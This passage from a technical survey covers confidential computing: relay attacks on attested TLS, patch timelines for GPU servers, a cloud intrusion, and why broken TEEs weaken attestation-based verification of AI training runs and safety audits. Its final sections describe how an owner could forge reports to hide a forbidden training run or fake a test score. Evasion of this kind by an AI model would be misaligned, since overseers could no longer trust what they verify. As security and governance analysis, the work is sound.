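If the second machine's protection holds, the attacker still cannot read the data. *TEE Anchor* therefore treats diversion as a threat only when it leads to a machine that someone can attack physically. An attacker can buy a suitable server and fit it with an interposer. As Sardar and colleagues point out, one compromised TEE anywhere in the world could then endanger every attested TLS connection. A client who chose a provider for its guards and locked racks would lose that protection.

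In a relay attack, the connection ends at a machine that needs no protection at all. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, describe the simplest case, in which the client relies on a random number to recognise a fresh report:

1. The client opens a connection and sends the random number, but it has reached the attacker's machine.
2. The attacker forwards the number to a genuine protected server.
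3. The genuine server signs a report that contains the number.
4. The attacker passes the report to the client, which finds the correct signature, measurements and number.
5. The client encrypts its data with keys it has agreed with the attacker.

Press coverage has blurred the two attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) presents the findings as diversion attacks but also describes a relay. The distinction matters because checking the server's identity stops diversion, while stopping a relay requires tying the report to a specific connection.

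### Why seven bindings failed

An attestation report has a field that the software in the VM can fill with any data. Attested TLS uses this field to connect the report to the TLS session. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks, to test seven ways of filling the field. They found relay attacks against all seven.

| Contents of the field | Used in |
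|---|---|
| Random number from the client's first TLS message | Meta's original design |
| Separate random number for attestation | None named |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | None named |
| Server's public key | None named |
| Attestation number and early exporter | None named |
| Attestation number and server's public key | Cocos AI, Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's updated design |
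| Attestation number, server's public key and early exporter | Version 6 of a draft internet standard |

A random number shows that a report is recent, but an attacker can pass the number on to the genuine server. The early exporter depends only on the client's first message, so it contains no secret shared with the server. The public key protects better, because the server must sign part of the TLS exchange with the matching private key. But an attacker who obtains the private key can produce this signature and present it with the genuine server's report. Combining the three values does not add a secret that only the client and the genuine server share.

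A private key can leak if an operator loads it into the VM from outside, or if a bug in the VM's software exposes it. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a later draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), adds that poor random numbers can also compromise the key. Certain AMD Zen 5 processors could return numbers that were not random enough while signalling success. The firmware that produces the attestation report does not check how the VM created its key, so a report can be valid even when an attacker can guess the key.

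All seven methods send the report during the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up the connection. Client and server first agree on a shared secret by Diffie–Hellman. They derive a temporary key for the rest of the handshake, and then the application key, which protects the client's data:

application key = f(shared secret, all handshake messages up to the server's last)

The report is one of those messages, so the server would need the finished report to calculate the application key. It therefore cannot put a value derived from that key into the report. A report sent at this stage can at most refer to the temporary handshake key, and at that point the client has not yet authenticated the server.

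How serious this is depends partly on how the server's private key can leak. *TEE Anchor* calls designs that include the server's certificate in the report "robust", because it assumes the key leaks only through a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues reject that assumption, noting that operators may load keys from outside and faulty software may leak them. These cases are plausible enough that a client should not rely on the assumption. Designs that use only a random number are still much weaker, because the attacker does not need the key at all.

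### Affected products

The best-documented case is CVE-2026-33697, a flaw in Cocos AI. This platform lets several parties run AI workloads in confidential VMs without revealing their data to one another. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. The attacker needs the server's temporary private key for the TLS handshake. Suggested workarounds included checking the firmware versions in the attestation report more strictly and requiring both sides to present certificates from a recognised authority.

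Cocos AI's own account, *TLS and TEEs*, says that the January 2026 findings also covered Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and the prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. Meta uses Private Processing for WhatsApp, and Contrast runs packaged programs in confidential VMs.

Sardar's group first reported the problem to a vendor on 7 October 2025, and the CVE followed on 26 March 2026. The consortium archived its prototype in July. Privasys, another affected company, moved two of its software packages to a different method on 4 September. According to the later draft by Sardar and colleagues, Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable in September.

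Closer study also found ordinary programming errors. In August 2026, Cocos AI disclosed that its software for checking AMD attestation reports could accept a report even if the field tying it to the connection was empty or missing. The advisory rated the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10. Redesigning the protocol would not prevent this kind of error, because the verifier would still have to check the binding.

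CVE-2026-33697 has a severity score of 7.5. The later draft compares this with 5.9 for Fabricked, 5.3 for BadRAM and no score for TEE.fail, and concludes that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for this. TEE.fail has no score because Intel and AMD consider it out of scope, and a relay attack on Cocos AI first requires a private key. The draft also notes that Heartbleed, a 2014 OpenSSL flaw, had the same score as CVE-2026-33697. But anyone on the internet could exploit Heartbleed, while OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the Cocos AI attack as highly complex and requiring local access.

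Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, objected to headlines about a broken "core trust mechanism". Its *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* accepts the findings but says the flaw is in a particular protocol construction and leaves the hardware and remote attestation intact. Anjuna has a commercial reason to say so. Its description of the flaw is correct, but the distinction is of little use to a client who has already sent data to the wrong machine.

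### What the standards group is changing

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standards for TLS, has a working group on attested TLS called SEAT. Sardar (2026), who argued for creating the group, says it is the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter. Researchers are therefore meant to test designs with tools such as ProVerif before the designs become standards. The draft that combined all three values was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July 2026.

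The main alternative is post-handshake attestation. Client and server first complete a normal TLS handshake, in which the client checks the server's certificate. The server then sends its attestation report over the encrypted connection. By this time the application key exists, so the report can include a value derived from the finished session. A relay attacker has separate connections to the client and the genuine server, with different secrets, so the value in the genuine server's report would not match the one the client calculates.

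Post-handshake attestation requires an extra exchange of messages, which delays the start of a connection. In 2024, Sardar preferred attestation during the handshake for that reason and expected formal verification to make it secure. The analysis instead found attacks, and *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) proposed the post-handshake design. A server can also repeat post-handshake attestation during a long connection, whereas attestation during the handshake describes the server only at the start.

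The working group has not settled the question. A competing draft keeps the report in the handshake, changes the contents of the field, and adds later reports over the open connection. Sardar and colleagues object that the new contents still include no shared secret. They accept that the later reports may stop relay attacks, but argue that these would make the one in the handshake unnecessary.

Existing services may not have to wait for a standard. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection and checks the service's identity separately. It requires no changes to applications, certificates or TLS libraries. The tests ran in a confidential VM on a processor from the Chinese company Hygon, so performance on Intel and AMD servers may differ.

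### Access and repair compared

The attacks on attested TLS can be carried out with less access to the victim's server than DDRop, and software can fix them.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Can software fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| DDRop | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and one short visit to install an interposer | Perhaps in part; freshness needs new hardware |
| Diversion | Control of the network route and a second machine running the approved software; reading the data also requires breaking that machine's TEE | Yes, by checking the server's identity |
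| Relay | A position between client and server and, if the report includes the server's public key, the matching private key | Yes, by tying the report to the finished session |

Relay is the more immediate problem for a company worried about outside attackers, who might get a leaked key but are unlikely to get into the server room. DDRop is the greater concern if the suspect owns the data centre, because the owner already has all the access the attack requires.

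The software fixes also depend on the hardware protection that DDRop breaks. Post-handshake attestation relies on the approved software to put the correct session value in the report. With DDRop, an attacker can run different software under the approved measurement, and that software can insert the session value of any connection the attacker chooses. A certificate would still confirm who operates the server, but if the operator is the attacker, the attacker already has a valid certificate.

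## How a fix reaches a GPU server and the people who check it

Software can fix the relay and diversion attacks, and AMD has written new firmware to counter the attacks on SEV-SNP's ownership table. Some flaws have no fix that can be installed. Where a fix exists, it protects customers only once the data centre's operator has installed it and verifiers refuse machines that lack it. Several companies have to act first, and each can add weeks of delay.

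### What needs updating on one server

A server with protected GPUs runs code from many suppliers. The table shows who supplies each part, who installs it, and a flaw that an update to that part addressed.

| Component | Who supplies the fix | Who installs it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor microcode | Intel or AMD, through the BIOS or an operating system package | Operator | CacheWarp |
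| AMD Secure Processor firmware | AMD | Operator | Mior |
| TDX module | Intel | Operator | TDXdown |
| BIOS | Server maker, using platform firmware from Intel or AMD | Operator | RMPocalypse |
| GPU and GPU-board firmware | NVIDIA | Operator | Debugging flaw of September 2025 |
| GPU driver | NVIDIA | Customer in protected mode, usually the operator otherwise | CVE-2026-24187 |
| Operating system inside the VM | The system's supplier | Customer | Transient scheduler attacks on Zen 5 |
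| Attestation software | NVIDIA, Intel or another supplier | Verifier | Flaws fixed in version 2.6.5 of NVIDIA's kit |

In protected mode, the customer has to update the GPU driver, which the operator would often do on an ordinary GPU server. The driver runs inside the confidential VM, so the operator cannot update it from outside. A customer used to renting GPUs with a maintained driver could easily overlook this.

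NVIDIA maintains several branches of its driver and releases security fixes for each. For CVE-2026-24190, a driver flaw with a severity score of 7.8, Secualive's *NVIDIAのgpu display driverにおける認証の欠如に関する脆弱性* (2026) lists corrected versions that include 535.309.01, 580.159.03 and 595.71.05. A customer whose protected setup depends on the 580 branch can therefore get the fix without switching branches, which lowers the risk of a crash like the one CENSUS had with an unapproved version. The verifier still needs NVIDIA's reference values for the exact new version, because it looks them up by version number.

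The operator may also have NVIDIA software to update. The 2026 updates that the UAE Cyber Security Council described also covered vGPU, NVIDIA's software for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines. NVIDIA publishes separate bulletins for the firmware on the boards that carry the GPUs. In early 2025, it listed the flaws in its eight-GPU Hopper boards under their own entry, which an operator who followed only the driver bulletins would have missed.

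### From a private report to a restarted server

Researchers usually report a flaw to the vendor privately and agree on a publication date. The GPUThor team reported its attack to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026 and also informed Google, Microsoft and AWS, according to CyberInsider (2026). NVIDIA published its notice on 21 August, 114 days after the report and four days before the paper came out. The three cloud companies could prepare before the flaw became public, which is when smaller operators learned of it.

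NVIDIA had no patch at the end of that period. In its notice, it advised owners to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reconsider which customers share a GPU. The affected workstation cards have no protected mode, so a remote customer cannot use GPU attestation to check whether the operator followed this advice. The researchers planned to release their attack code on 15 November, 86 days after the notice.

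A processor vendor's fix often passes through the server maker. AMD gives server makers new platform firmware, and each maker builds it into a BIOS for its own boards, so an operator has to wait for the maker of its server. For the SGX flaws, this step took weeks or months.

Microcode can take a faster route, because Linux can load it from an ordinary software package. AMD's microcode against transient scheduler attacks on Zen 5 was in the standard Linux firmware package from 23 September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). Google published its warning about seven weeks later, so an operator who installed routine updates could have had the microcode before knowing why it mattered. The microcode wasn't a complete fix. AMD says that servers customers run themselves need both platform firmware and operating system updates,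 and that the mitigation may reduce performance.

Operators then have to take machines out of service. A notice from the University of Geneva's computing service, UNIGE's *[Action Notice] GPU Draining and Driver Update*, describes a common method. Staff tested a new GPU driver on one machine, then stopped giving new work to the others and updated and restarted each one as it became free. That update was meant to fix problems users had reported, but a security update can proceed the same way. The method keeps most of the cluster running, but for a while some machines have the old version and some the new.

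Cloud customers may have to act too. Google first protected its hosts against attacks between VMs, and between VMs and the host. Customers on Zen 5 machines still had to protect programs inside a VM from one another:

1. The customer installs a corrected operating system kernel when its supplier releases one.
2. Google updates the description of the processor that the VM receives, so that the new kernel knows it can turn on its protection.
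3. The customer stops the VM completely and starts it again. Google warns that restarting the operating system inside the VM "isn't enough".

The Hacker News points out that Google did not tell customers how to find out when the second step had reached their VM. As of 12 November, Debian, a widely used Linux system, had fixed the newest of the three flaws only in its unstable development branch.

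Fully stopping a confidential VM is more disruptive than stopping an ordinary one, because the customer has to attest the new VM and its GPU before releasing any secrets to them. If an outside key service holds the key to the model's encrypted disk, it can withhold the key unless the attestation shows the new version. An operator then cannot postpone the update and keep receiving the key.

### How a verifier enforces the update

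Verifiers have to tell patched machines from unpatched ones remotely. Intel designed TCB recovery for this purpose before Foreshadow, and AMD added version numbers to its keys after researchers broke the first generation of SEV. Both methods depend on the verifier choosing a minimum version, or accepting the vendor's choice.

A match with NVIDIA's reference values shows that a GPU's firmware is genuine, but not necessarily safe. An old version with a known flaw can still match the list NVIDIA signed for that version, unless NVIDIA revokes the list's certificate. The verifier therefore needs its own rule, such as requiring Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later on an H100. It should add the new reference values before operators begin updating and raise the minimum version only after they finish, because raising it earlier would reject machines that have not been updated yet.

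On AMD servers, a customer can require a higher version as soon as AMD releases it. A customer who uses Intel's default tables may wait up to twelve months for Intel to change the status of unpatched machines, although a stricter policy can shorten the wait. A service with many customers may hesitate to impose a stricter policy because, if only a third of its machines have the new BIOS, the policy would immediately remove the other two thirds.

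A version number is useful to a verifier only if it changes with every part of the fix. AMD's signing keys depend on the versions of the SEV firmware, the microcode and the Secure Processor's small operating system. The server maker's BIOS code has no such number, because SEV-SNP treats the BIOS as hostile, so a verifier cannot confirm a BIOS change from the attestation report. AMD can instead have the Secure Processor check what the BIOS did and refuse to start SEV-SNP if something is wrong.

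Verifiers also depend on the vendor to say which products have a flaw. When researchers disclosed the transient scheduler attacks in July 2025, AMD said that Zen 5 processors were not vulnerable to two of them. AMD had corrected this by November 2026, but until it did, a verifier who trusted the original statement had no reason to require a fix on Zen 5 servers. The mistake may have done little harm, since Google rated the flaws as medium severity and neither company reported any exploitation, but it would have been much worse if the flaws had allowed forged reports.

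### Four patch histories

The table below compares the two AMD attacks from November 2026 with GPUThor and TEE.fail. The AMD dates come from The Hacker News, and the dates for the GPUThor notice and code come from The Next Web.

| Attack | Before publication | Publication | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mior | AMD dated new SEV firmware 12 August 2026 | Week of 13 November 2026 | Platform firmware planned for December |
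| SKYFALL | AMD dated new microcode 12 August 2026 | Week of 13 November 2026 | Platform firmware planned for November |
| GPUThor | Researchers told NVIDIA on 29 April 2026 | NVIDIA's notice on 21 August, paper on 25 August | Attack code planned for 15 November, no patch |
| TEE.fail | No patch | 28 October 2025 | No patch; Intel and AMD call it out of scope |

AMD had part of the fix ready three months before Mior and SKYFALL became public, which is better than Intel managed for ÆPIC Leak. But both attacks became public before the whole fix had reached operators. The platform firmware for Mior was due up to seven weeks after the attack was published in November, and AMD scheduled the fixes for its embedded chips even later. During that time, anyone could read how Mior worked, but many operators could not yet install the complete update.

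### How long Mior stays usable

Strictly, the exposure window for Mior opened when the first vulnerable processor went into service, and nobody knows whether anyone found the flaw before the researchers did. A more practical starting point is 12 August 2026, the date on the new SEV firmware, because an attacker who compared it with the previous version might have noticed what AMD had changed.

The end of the window depends on steps that had not happened by early December. The calculation below assumes that AMD delivers the platform firmware on December 31, that the server maker then takes 52 days (the SGX median), and that the operator needs another 30 days to restart every machine. The 30 days are a guess, and the 52 days are a rough estimate because van Schaik and colleagues counted from public disclosure, not from the day the maker received the code.

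| Event | Date | Days since 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's new SEV firmware | 12 August 2026 | 0 |
| Mior is public | 13 November 2026 | 93 |
| Server makers receive platform firmware | 31 December 2026 | 141 |
| Server maker releases a BIOS | 21 February 2027 | 193 |
| Operator restarts the last server and the verifier raises its minimum | 23 March 2027 | 223 |

On these assumptions, the window lasts 223 days, and the attack method is public for 130 of them. If the SEV firmware alone stops the attack, an operator could install it early and a verifier could require it on the day of publication, which would cut the window to 93 days. If the server maker took 125 days, Lenovo's median, instead of 52, the window would grow to 296 days.

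A verifier controls only the last step but can influence the others by announcing a deadline. Operators have a stronger reason to restart their servers in January if they know reports from old firmware will fail in February.

The same calculation cannot be completed for GPUThor or TEE.fail. By early December 2026, TEE.fail had been public for more than 400 days, and no version number separated safe machines from vulnerable ones. Verifiers can end the exposure only by refusing the affected processors or by accepting them only from places they believe are secure.

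### Flaws that need a new chip

A vendor's ability to repair a flaw depends mainly on whether the flawed part can be changed after manufacture. Microcode, the SEV firmware and the TDX module can all be updated, so AMD could stop CacheWarp, and Intel could correct the timing check that TDXdown bypassed. BadRAM used altered hardware, but a firmware check at startup was enough to detect duplicate addresses.

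No update can change the circuit that encrypts memory, so Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop have no complete fix on existing processors. The ROM code that the 2021 voltage glitch attacked can't be updated either.

GPU memory has the same problem. GPUThor suggests stronger error correction and two defences already used in DDR5. Refresh Management has the memory controller give a chip extra time to refresh its rows after heavy use. Per-Row Activation Counting has the chip count how often each row is activated, so that it can protect the neighbours of a frequently activated row. Owners of existing cards can only make the attack slower and easier to notice.

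Outsiders still do not know whether one of the two faults behind Fabricked is in the silicon. If it is, AMD's firmware has to find every device route that could cause trouble.

A hardware flaw also makes firmware fixes harder to enforce. An operator who has used the voltage glitch to extract a Zen 3 server's secrets can leave SEV-SNP unpatched against RMPocalypse and sign a report that names the newest firmware. An operator who holds a key stolen through TEE.fail can do much the same on an Intel server. Raising the minimum version is still worthwhile because it stops attackers who work only through software, but it does not stop an owner who has physically extracted the keys.

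### What revoking a stolen key achieves

If Intel learned that someone had stolen a processor's certification key, it could add the corresponding certificate to a public list of revoked ones. Verifiers that download the list would then reject every report that depends on the certificate, including reports from ordinary computers that an attacker was using the key to pass off as TDX machines.

Revocation does not recover data that customers have already sent, and it requires somebody to notice the theft. A forged report has a valid signature and whatever measurements the customer expects, so checking it more carefully does not help. A verifier might become suspicious if one processor's key appeared in several countries on the same day, or signed for more VMs than the machine could run. A patient attacker could avoid both signs by using each key for a single machine.

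The revocation list also has to reach the verifier. If the verifier rejects every report when the revocation server is unreachable, an outage stops its customers' work. If it accepts reports without checking the list, an attacker who can block the connection can keep using a revoked key.

If attackers bought a server to extract its key, revoking the key makes that server useless to them, but they can buy another. If they extracted the key from a processor in a cloud provider's data centre, an honest provider loses a working machine. AMD or Intel may be able to give the processor new keys by raising its version number, which is a reasonable remedy after a firmware flaw but not after TEE.fail.

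Revoking a GPU's device identity key would be more final, because NVIDIA fuses the key into the chip at the factory and it cannot be replaced. The GPU would no longer pass attestation. It could still do ordinary work, but its owner could not sell it as protected capacity.

Vendors could also revoke a whole generation of processors. This would have been the consistent response to the voltage glitch, which worked on every EPYC generation that then supported SEV, but it would have shut out every customer on those processors, including the large majority whose operators had not attacked anything. Vendors are therefore unlikely to do this for a flaw they consider out of scope. Intel's announcement on TEE.fail, for example, includes neither an update nor new keys.

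Several attacks, including Fabricked, Mior and DDRop, leave no stolen key to revoke. A verifier that detected a relay like the one in TEE.fail could block the borrowed GPU, but that GPU might belong to a cloud provider that rented it out in good faith, and the attacker could rent another. Lists of approved processors avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on evidence of theft.

### The NHN Cloud intrusion

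The attacks on TEEs described so far took place in laboratories. In November 2026, intruders used flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver to attack a working cloud run by NHN Cloud, a large South Korean provider that also runs the country's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. They did not attack the GPUs' protected mode. NHN Cloud has more than 7,200 customers, including the Bank of Korea and several government bodies, according to *Удар по фундаменту ИИ. Через драйверы NVIDIA взломали национальный ИИ-центр Южной Кореи* (Antipov, 2026).

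NHN Cloud confirmed in a notice on 6 December that an outsider had gained unauthorised access and installed malware, as quoted by 이 (2026) in *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중*. The first recorded attempt was at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. The attacker exploited the driver to get into a container, a package that separates one customer's software from another's while sharing the host's operating system. NHN Cloud later found malware on some hypervisors, and signs that customers' virtual servers on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside systems. It had not confirmed any leak of personal data.

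KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) notes that NHN Cloud had not named the flaw or the driver version, or explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. The driver is a plausible route because it runs with high privileges in a kernel that all the containers share, but NHN Cloud has not said so.

NVIDIA had disclosed five serious driver flaws on 30 September, most of which could let an attacker run code or gain privileges. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) says it is unknown whether the intruders used any of them. If they did, the fix had been available for 60 days by the first attempt. Faster patching would not have kept them out if they used a flaw that NVIDIA did not yet know about.

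NHN Cloud blocked the attacker's addresses, isolated the machines involved, disabled the interface of a compromised management tool and withdrew access rights that might have leaked. It also replaced credentials and applied patches, without saying which ones. It reported the breach to the Korea Internet & Security Agency and restored its programming interfaces in all regions on the morning of 7 December. Unlike passwords and access rights, a key fused into a processor is not easy to replace.

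None of these accounts mentions confidential VMs, against which the attack would have gone differently. In protected mode the driver runs inside the customer's VM, so a flaw in it gives an attacker access to that VM's kernel but not directly to the host. An intruder who reached the hypervisor by another route would find the VM's memory encrypted.

That protection holds only if the operator has kept the processor up to date. BreakFAST and Staleus require only control of the hypervisor on a Zen 4 or Zen 5 server, and the NHN Cloud intruders got malware onto hypervisors from outside the company. A provider that postpones AMD's firmware because it trusts its own staff is therefore still taking a risk. A customer can check the firmware's version through attestation. No attestation report covers the host's driver, so the customer has to ask the provider how quickly it installs NVIDIA's updates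 and take its word.

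## Why a break defeats verification that rests on attestation

A customer who rents a protected GPU uses attestation to check a supplier, but a regulator or treaty partner would use it to check the machine's owner, who may have broken a rule and want to hide it. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines AI verification as the ability to independently confirm how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that such tools would let both countries pace AI development without naively trusting each other.

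People have proposed using protected chips to check the size of a training run, which model a server runs, the result of a safety test and the location of a chip. All these uses depend on a signing key that the chip's owner cannot copy or misuse. The attacks on host processors showed that an owner can sometimes do both.

### What the proposals take from the chip

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check that nobody had secretly trained a model larger than the rules allow. At random moments, firmware on each AI chip would copy the part of the neural network in the chip's memory and store a hash of it. The owner would keep a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector could later pick a stored hash, ask for the matching record and rerun parts of the training to check that the record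 was real. Because the moments are random, the owner could not swap in harmless weights just before a copy.

Shavit's scheme needs signed firmware that the owner cannot replace with an older version, and attestation that this firmware is running. In one version, the chip also signs each hash with a private key and sends the signed hash to the inspector's server. For AI chips that lack these features, Shavit suggests permanently tying the chip to a host processor that has them and letting the processor run the logging. An attack on the host would then reach the logs directly. Shavit already conceded that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine both a chip's attestation and its firmware checks, and therefore added physical inspections of randomly chosen chips.

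*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of evidence. Only one relies on security features inside the AI chips, while the others use network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. In the on-chip layer, chips would sign a certificate for each piece of work, stating for example that a model came from particular code and data. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only approved firmware, would prevent the owner from deleting certificates or not creating them. Confidential computing would let an inspector test a model without seeing its weights.

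Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for verification. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies, and they extend their criticism to the processors that sit beside AI chips. They expect that, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will have design flaws that nobody can repair. Replacing four million H100s because of such a flaw would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. They allow that existing mechanisms may turn out to be secure enough, but they wrote this three months before TEE.fail.

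Confidential computing has a larger role in one of the two main designs in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). In that design, chips in ordinary data centres would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix which code and data a computation used without revealing them. The owner would later supply the code and data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. Software there would check them against the commitments and the rules. The other design gets its commitments from networking equipment.

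The first design could start sooner because many AI chips already have the necessary features, but it works only if the owner has not copied the key in each chip. Harack and colleagues warn that confidential computing may not be robust enough for agreements between states. They cite NVIDIA, which treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. Harack and colleagues' design assumes that both sides have inspected all the hardware and monitor it continuously.

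For safety tests, the most concrete system comes from Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*. It works as follows:

1. The developer sends an encrypted model to a TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions.
2. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and hashes of the model, code and questions. The statement goes into a public log.
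3. When someone later uses the model, a TEE checks that it has loaded the model with the same hash. It signs each answer together with the prompt and the test score.

The user can keep the signed answer as evidence. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use such records to prove in court that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

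Their prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It produced fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU, although they expect a version on protected GPUs to be much faster. They wrote that memory encryption denies physical attackers access to data in use. A few months later, TEE.fail contradicted this for Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which they say could also run the system. Nobody has published the same result for Nitro.

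Schnabl and colleagues concede that everyone has to trust the maker of the TEE. To reduce this dependence, they suggest repeating an audit on TEEs from different makers, so that each party can choose which result to believe. A cheater would find it harder to forge all the results, but the model and the test questions would be less safe, because one broken TEE would be enough to leak them.

Governments have begun to try such methods. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation to prove that an AI agent's guardrails, the safety checks around it, ran. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four commercial model providers it examined offered NVIDIA's protected mode through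 their programming interfaces. It judged that they could adapt existing technology if a regulator required attested use of models within two to three years.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies scale as the central limitation because, by its account, protected mode could not yet cover several GPUs. NVIDIA's eight-GPU modes have partly removed that limitation, but a run on thousands of GPUs would still need reports from hundreds of servers. The paper also considers the H100 especially relevant to governance because its TEE is on the AI chip itself. This gives too little weight to the confidential VM on the host, where most of the attacks have succeeded.

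### Checking where a chip is

NVIDIA has developed software that estimates which country a GPU is in. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that customers would choose whether to install it. The software builds on the GPU's confidential computing features and measures how long signals take to travel to and from NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware about a service for monitoring the health and inventory of GPUs, but did not formally confirm that the service could locate them.

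US law may soon require some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling AI chips to China, would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism". Rehman (2026) explains in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement, and would choose among several options, including periodic audits and location signals. Another option, "company attestations", appears to mean statements by the companies themselves rather than hardware attestation.

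The Semiconductor Industry Association said the bill's tracking requirements might be infeasible. NVIDIA is a member, but its representatives told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that by 3 December, congressional leaders had approved adding three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act was apparently one of them.

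Location checks depend less on the host processor than the other uses do, if the GPU answers with its own key. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but to make a distant GPU seem close, the owner would need a copy of its key near NVIDIA's server, and nobody has published a way to extract that key. In practice, the limit on distance is much looser because internet detours and the GPU's processing time lengthen the reply. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the bill, argues that location checks would be unreliable and ineffective at scale.

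### The suspect has the access that vendors exclude

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that because the vendors exclude physical attacks, anyone who relies on an attestation report has to judge the machine's surroundings separately. The survey describes Microsoft's and Google's confidential computing services as essentially joint products, in which the chip vendor supplies the TEE and the cloud company guards the building.

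But if a regulator wants to check Microsoft itself, the guards work for the company under suspicion. A government that hides a forbidden training run in its own data centre also decides who may open the servers.

The owner also has the control over the hypervisor and the BIOS that Fabricked and Mior require. An attack that usually fails, such as the voltage glitch, is still practical because the owner can repeat it in private until it works.

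*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) treats physical attacks, side channels and secret cooperation with vendors as within scope for a treaty. Gloria Z describes key extraction with an interposer as comparatively easy for a state. CENSUS had warned that Intel could forge a report, and Gloria Z sees the same risk with AMD and NVIDIA. In a treaty between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors would have to consider whether the US government could obtain forged reports from any of the three companies.

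Gloria Z still thinks TEEs could support AI governance in the long run. Companies want to sell private AI services, so they have a commercial reason to fix security flaws and let outsiders check their software. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a hostile state, which Gloria Z acknowledges would bring a company little benefit.

### One key can vouch for many machines

A report forged with a stolen attestation key passes the same checks as a genuine one, so whoever holds the key can vouch for any machine, even one that does not exist.

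The WireTap researchers needed less than 45 minutes to get a key, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Their forged reports passed Intel's own verification library. They demonstrated the attack on four blockchain networks and used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network, which sent them its master key.

Each attestation key belongs to one processor, so a verifier can limit the damage by keeping a list of servers and expecting a different key from each. The owner would then have to extract a key from every server whose attestations they wanted to forge. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs in servers of eight has 1,250 servers. At 45 minutes each (an assumption, since that figure comes from an older kind of memory), extracting all the keys would take about 940 hours. Six technicians working 40 hours a week could finish in four weeks.

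The list doesn't help detect DDRop, because each false report comes from the right machine and is signed with the right key. But the owner needs an interposer in every server that sends false reports.

The table shows what an owner could gain if the host processor's reports were false but the GPU's own key remained safe.

| What the verifier wants to know | What the owner could do |
|---|---|
| Size of a training run | Report that servers training a forbidden model are serving a permitted one |
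| Model on a server | Run one model while reporting software that loads only another |
| Result of a safety test | Publish a score for a test that never ran |
| Location of a chip | Little, if the GPU signs its own replies |

An inspector might be able to use Shavit's logs to catch an owner who invented hashes, because each hash has to match a training record that the inspector can rerun. The owner could get around this by doing a permitted training run on a few machines, taking real hashes from it, and signing them as though all the machines had taken part. Only the claim about which chips produced the training record would be false.

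### Breaks of secrecy and breaks of attestation

Attacks such as SKYFALL reveal secrets without falsifying attestation reports. They could expose a hospital's patient records, but a regulator checking a company's training runs would not directly lose any evidence, because the report still describes the software that is running.

An attack can also defeat verification without exposing anyone's data. For example, an owner could use Fabricked to copy an approved measurement into another VM, and the regulator could no longer tell what that machine is running. A verifier who hears that an attack "leaks data" or "breaks confidential computing" therefore learns little until they know whether it also lets an attacker produce a false report.

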